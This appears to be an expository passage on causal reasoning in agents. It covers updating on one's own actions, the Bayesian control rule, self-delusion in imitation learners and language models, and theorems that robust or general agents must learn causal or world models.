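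Plotted against c, this value forms two straight lines that meet at 0.4 and bend upwards, so free information can't lower it on average. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proves that the value has this general shape in planning problems with a limited number of steps, where the agent is unsure of the current state and of how an unknown change has altered the causal model. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the state and the change, so it can use standard planning methods.

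An agent that runs its own experiments has to decide what to count as evidence. If it does a and then observes o, it should normally update its probability for each model by

P(M | do(a), o) ∝ P(M) × P(o | do(a), M)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula includes the probability of the result under each model but leaves out the probability of the act. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, explain why with the example of a statistician who draws a simulated value from her own model of a process. She would never treat this value as new data about the process, because it only reflects what she already believed. But if she feeds the value into the process and gets a response, that response is data, and she has to interpret it taking into account the value she fed in.

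Ortega and Braun go further and call it "logically inconsistent" to draw inferences from one's own actions, which is too strong. If Cheryl's potassium deficiency influenced her past breakfasts in a way she didn't notice, then her eating a banana yesterday is evidence that she had a deficiency then. An agent is right to leave out the probability of its act when its choice depended only on its recorded history and on irrelevant noise. Under the same condition, it can learn the effects of its acts from its own records.

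### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun apply this form of updating to an agent that faces one of several possible environments and already knows a good policy for each. Their method, the Bayesian control rule, repeats four steps:

1. Draw one of the environments at random, according to the agent's current probabilities.
2. Take the act that the policy for that environment recommends.
3. Observe the result.
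4. Multiply the probability of each environment by the probability it gave to that result, and rescale.

Ortega and Braun derive the Bayesian control rule by looking for the agent whose behaviour would differ least, on average, from that of an expert who knew the environment. They measure the difference by the extra information needed to encode the expert's behaviour using the agent's probabilities. They first treat actions and observations alike, which leads to an agent that takes its own acts as evidence about the environment. When they treat past actions as interventions instead, they get the Bayesian control rule.

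For slot machines, the Bayesian control rule amounts to Thompson sampling. Ortega and Braun tested it on machines with ten arms, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds. After doing worse in the early rounds, it eventually did about as well as the Gittins index method, which works out in advance how best to balance exploring against winning. Calculating the Gittins indices took several hours, while the Bayesian control rule needed no preparation. A simpler method, which usually plays the arm with the best record so far, got stuck and played the best arm only about 60 per cent of the time.

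Ortega and Braun prove that, with finitely many possible environments, the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert under two conditions. First, the evidence against each wrong environment must not vary too much between runs. Second, if two environments look the same while the agent follows the right policy for one of them, the policies for both must come to agree. The second condition excludes cases like two maps of a town that show the same streets near home but give different routes through them. If neither route leaves those streets, the agent can't learn from what it sees which map is correct.

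The Bayesian control rule is designed for choices that an agent makes many times. Suppose the woman in the smoking example values smoking as much as avoiding 2 points of risk. Her policy would be to abstain under the causal model and to smoke under the gene model. The rule would make her smoke with probability 0.7, although smoking raises her risk by 4.5 points on average, which is more than it is worth to her. In a long series of choices, what the agent learns from such mistakes can make up for them. For a single choice, she should use Lewis's rule, because she has no later choices in which to use what she learns.

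### When a program takes its own acts as evidence

Leaving out the probability of one's own acts matters in practice because many AI programs learn by predicting recorded sequences of other agents' behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows the errors, called self-delusions, that can occur when such a program starts to act.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A program that sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside correctly learns that the expert's box always contains the prize. The program then has to open a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert and picks each box half of the time. If it then conditions on its own choice, it predicts a prize with probability 1. The correct figure is P(prize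 | do(open)) = 0.5, because the program's choice, unlike the expert's, doesn't depend on where the prize is.

The program would discover its error after one look in the box. When evidence is noisier, the error can persist through a long series of bad results. In another example, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program that imitates the expert gives each arm a probability of 0.2 of being the best. Suppose it plays arm 3 and loses.

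| Probability that arm 3 is the best | Counting the act as evidence | Treating the act as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After playing arm 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After losing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

A program that counts its act as evidence gives arm 3 a higher probability after playing it and losing than it did before. Each time the program plays arm 3, it multiplies the odds favoring arm 3 over any particular rival by 6, because the expert plays the best arm six times as often as any other. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so they double with each losing play.

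Ortega and colleagues report three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the program counted its acts as evidence, in one run it played arm 3 nineteen times and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In another it settled on arm 2. When it treated its acts as interventions, in all three runs it tried several arms and was mostly playing arm 1 by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows that the failures were not due to bad luck.

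The same problem can arise in language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. When a person writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, they have usually seen the menu, so the sentence is good evidence about what the restaurant serves. If a language model generates the sentence without any information about the menu, it isn't evidence about what the restaurant serves. But the model bases its next prediction on all the preceding text, including its own. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that goes back to offering cheeseburgers every time a customer corrects it. They add that training later models on generated text will reinforce the same errors.

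The size of the problem depends on how much of the expert's information the program also has. Go players have no hidden information, so a program that learns from records of their games has access to everything on the board that influenced their moves. Schulte and Poupart contrast this with a program that learns to drive from recordings that omit the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver could see. Ortega and colleagues also expect the errors to be small when later observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

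Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids the error. The program predicts what the expert would do and acts on that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then shows what they would have done in that situation, and the program is scored on the probability it gave to that act. Because the program's own acts during training don't depend on the hidden facts, it doesn't learn to treat them as evidence about those facts. The method needs an expert who can respond to situations the program has created. With only a fixed set of recordings, the program may do something the recorded expert didn't do, and then no recording shows what should come next. They describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

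A program can also learn the difference between seeing and doing from rewards. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on thousands of small causal models, each with five variables, one of them hidden. The network had four steps to gather information about a new model. An outside intervention then set one variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable that would have the highest value. In one test case, a method based only on correlations treated the −5 as evidence about the causes of that variable and chose wrongly. A network that had never seen an intervention while gathering information still chose as though the −5 were not evidence about those causes.

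### What a competent agent must know

These examples show that a causal model can help an agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent needs one to do well under a large enough range of changes to its environment. In their setting, the agent learns what has changed and has to choose well without further practice. They show that, in almost all such problems, the choices of a perfect agent determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility, including variables it can't observe.

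The smoking example shows how the proof works. Suppose a forecaster bets at even odds on whether a randomly chosen person will get cancer. With probability q, the person will receive a dose of radiation that is certain to cause cancer. Otherwise, the person will be made to smoke. The forecaster knows q but not which of the two will happen. If smoking causes the difference in the records, the probability of cancer is q + (1 − q) × 0.20, and a perfect forecaster starts betting on cancer when q passes 37.5 per cent. If a gene causes the difference, 0.11 replaces 0.20 in the formula, and the forecaster switches at 43.8 per cent. We can therefore find out whether smoking causes cancer by observing the value of q at which the forecaster switches.

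If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall from optimal performance when that shortfall is small. Weak causal links may then be impossible to detect. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find approximately optimal policies for all these changes.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent responds well to changes in every relevant variable, in any combination. With that assumption, it is perhaps not surprising that the agent's choices reveal how those variables are connected. It is less obvious that choices aimed at a single goal are enough to reveal this. The theorem concerns the information in the agent's choices as a whole, and doesn't show that the agent stores a causal model in any recognisable form or uses one to reason.

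Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as with a forecaster's bet. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this assumption, so the result also covers agents that change their environment, such as industrial robots.

An agent that only has to pursue new goals in the same environment needs to know less. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices reveal the approximate probability of each result of each act. For example, the agent can be asked to bet on whether an act will succeed at most k times in its next n attempts, or more often. The value of k at which it switches its bet shows how likely it thinks success is.

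The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer. Suppose an act has a given result with probability 0.2. If the agent does as well as possible on all goals with up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.08. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, this limit rises to 0.11. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 acts, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

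These probabilities leave out some causal facts. A robot that must keep a room warm and dry needs to know how the heater affects the temperature and the humidity, but it may not need to know whether the temperature affects the humidity at the same moment. It would need to know this if someone else took control of the temperature. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

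They also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needs to know which act is best, but not the probabilities. Similarly, if the woman deciding whether to smoke would accept 2 extra points of risk, she will make the same choice whether she thinks the probability that smoking is harmful is 0.3 or 0.9. An observer therefore can't infer much about her beliefs from her choice.

Most agents, like her, aren't told which causal model is true. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what such an agent has to remember from its own experience. Suppose a robot works in one of two buildings that look identical. In one, pushing a switch up turns on the light, and in the other, pushing it down does. The robot has tried a switch before and now has to use another. If it pushes the wrong way at most 10 per cent of the time in each building, its memory must contain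 enough information for someone reading it to guess the building correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

This applies only to differences that affect what the robot should do. If the buildings differed only in the colour of the wiring, it could forget which one it was in. Similarly, an agent following Lewis's rule can merge dependency hypotheses if each of its options has the same value under all of them. A robot that remembers only "up" or "down" can turn on the light, but nobody could work out from its memory how often the switches fail. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the robot's memory allowed accurate predictions about a rich enough set of further goals, that memory would also contain approximate probabilities for the results of each act.
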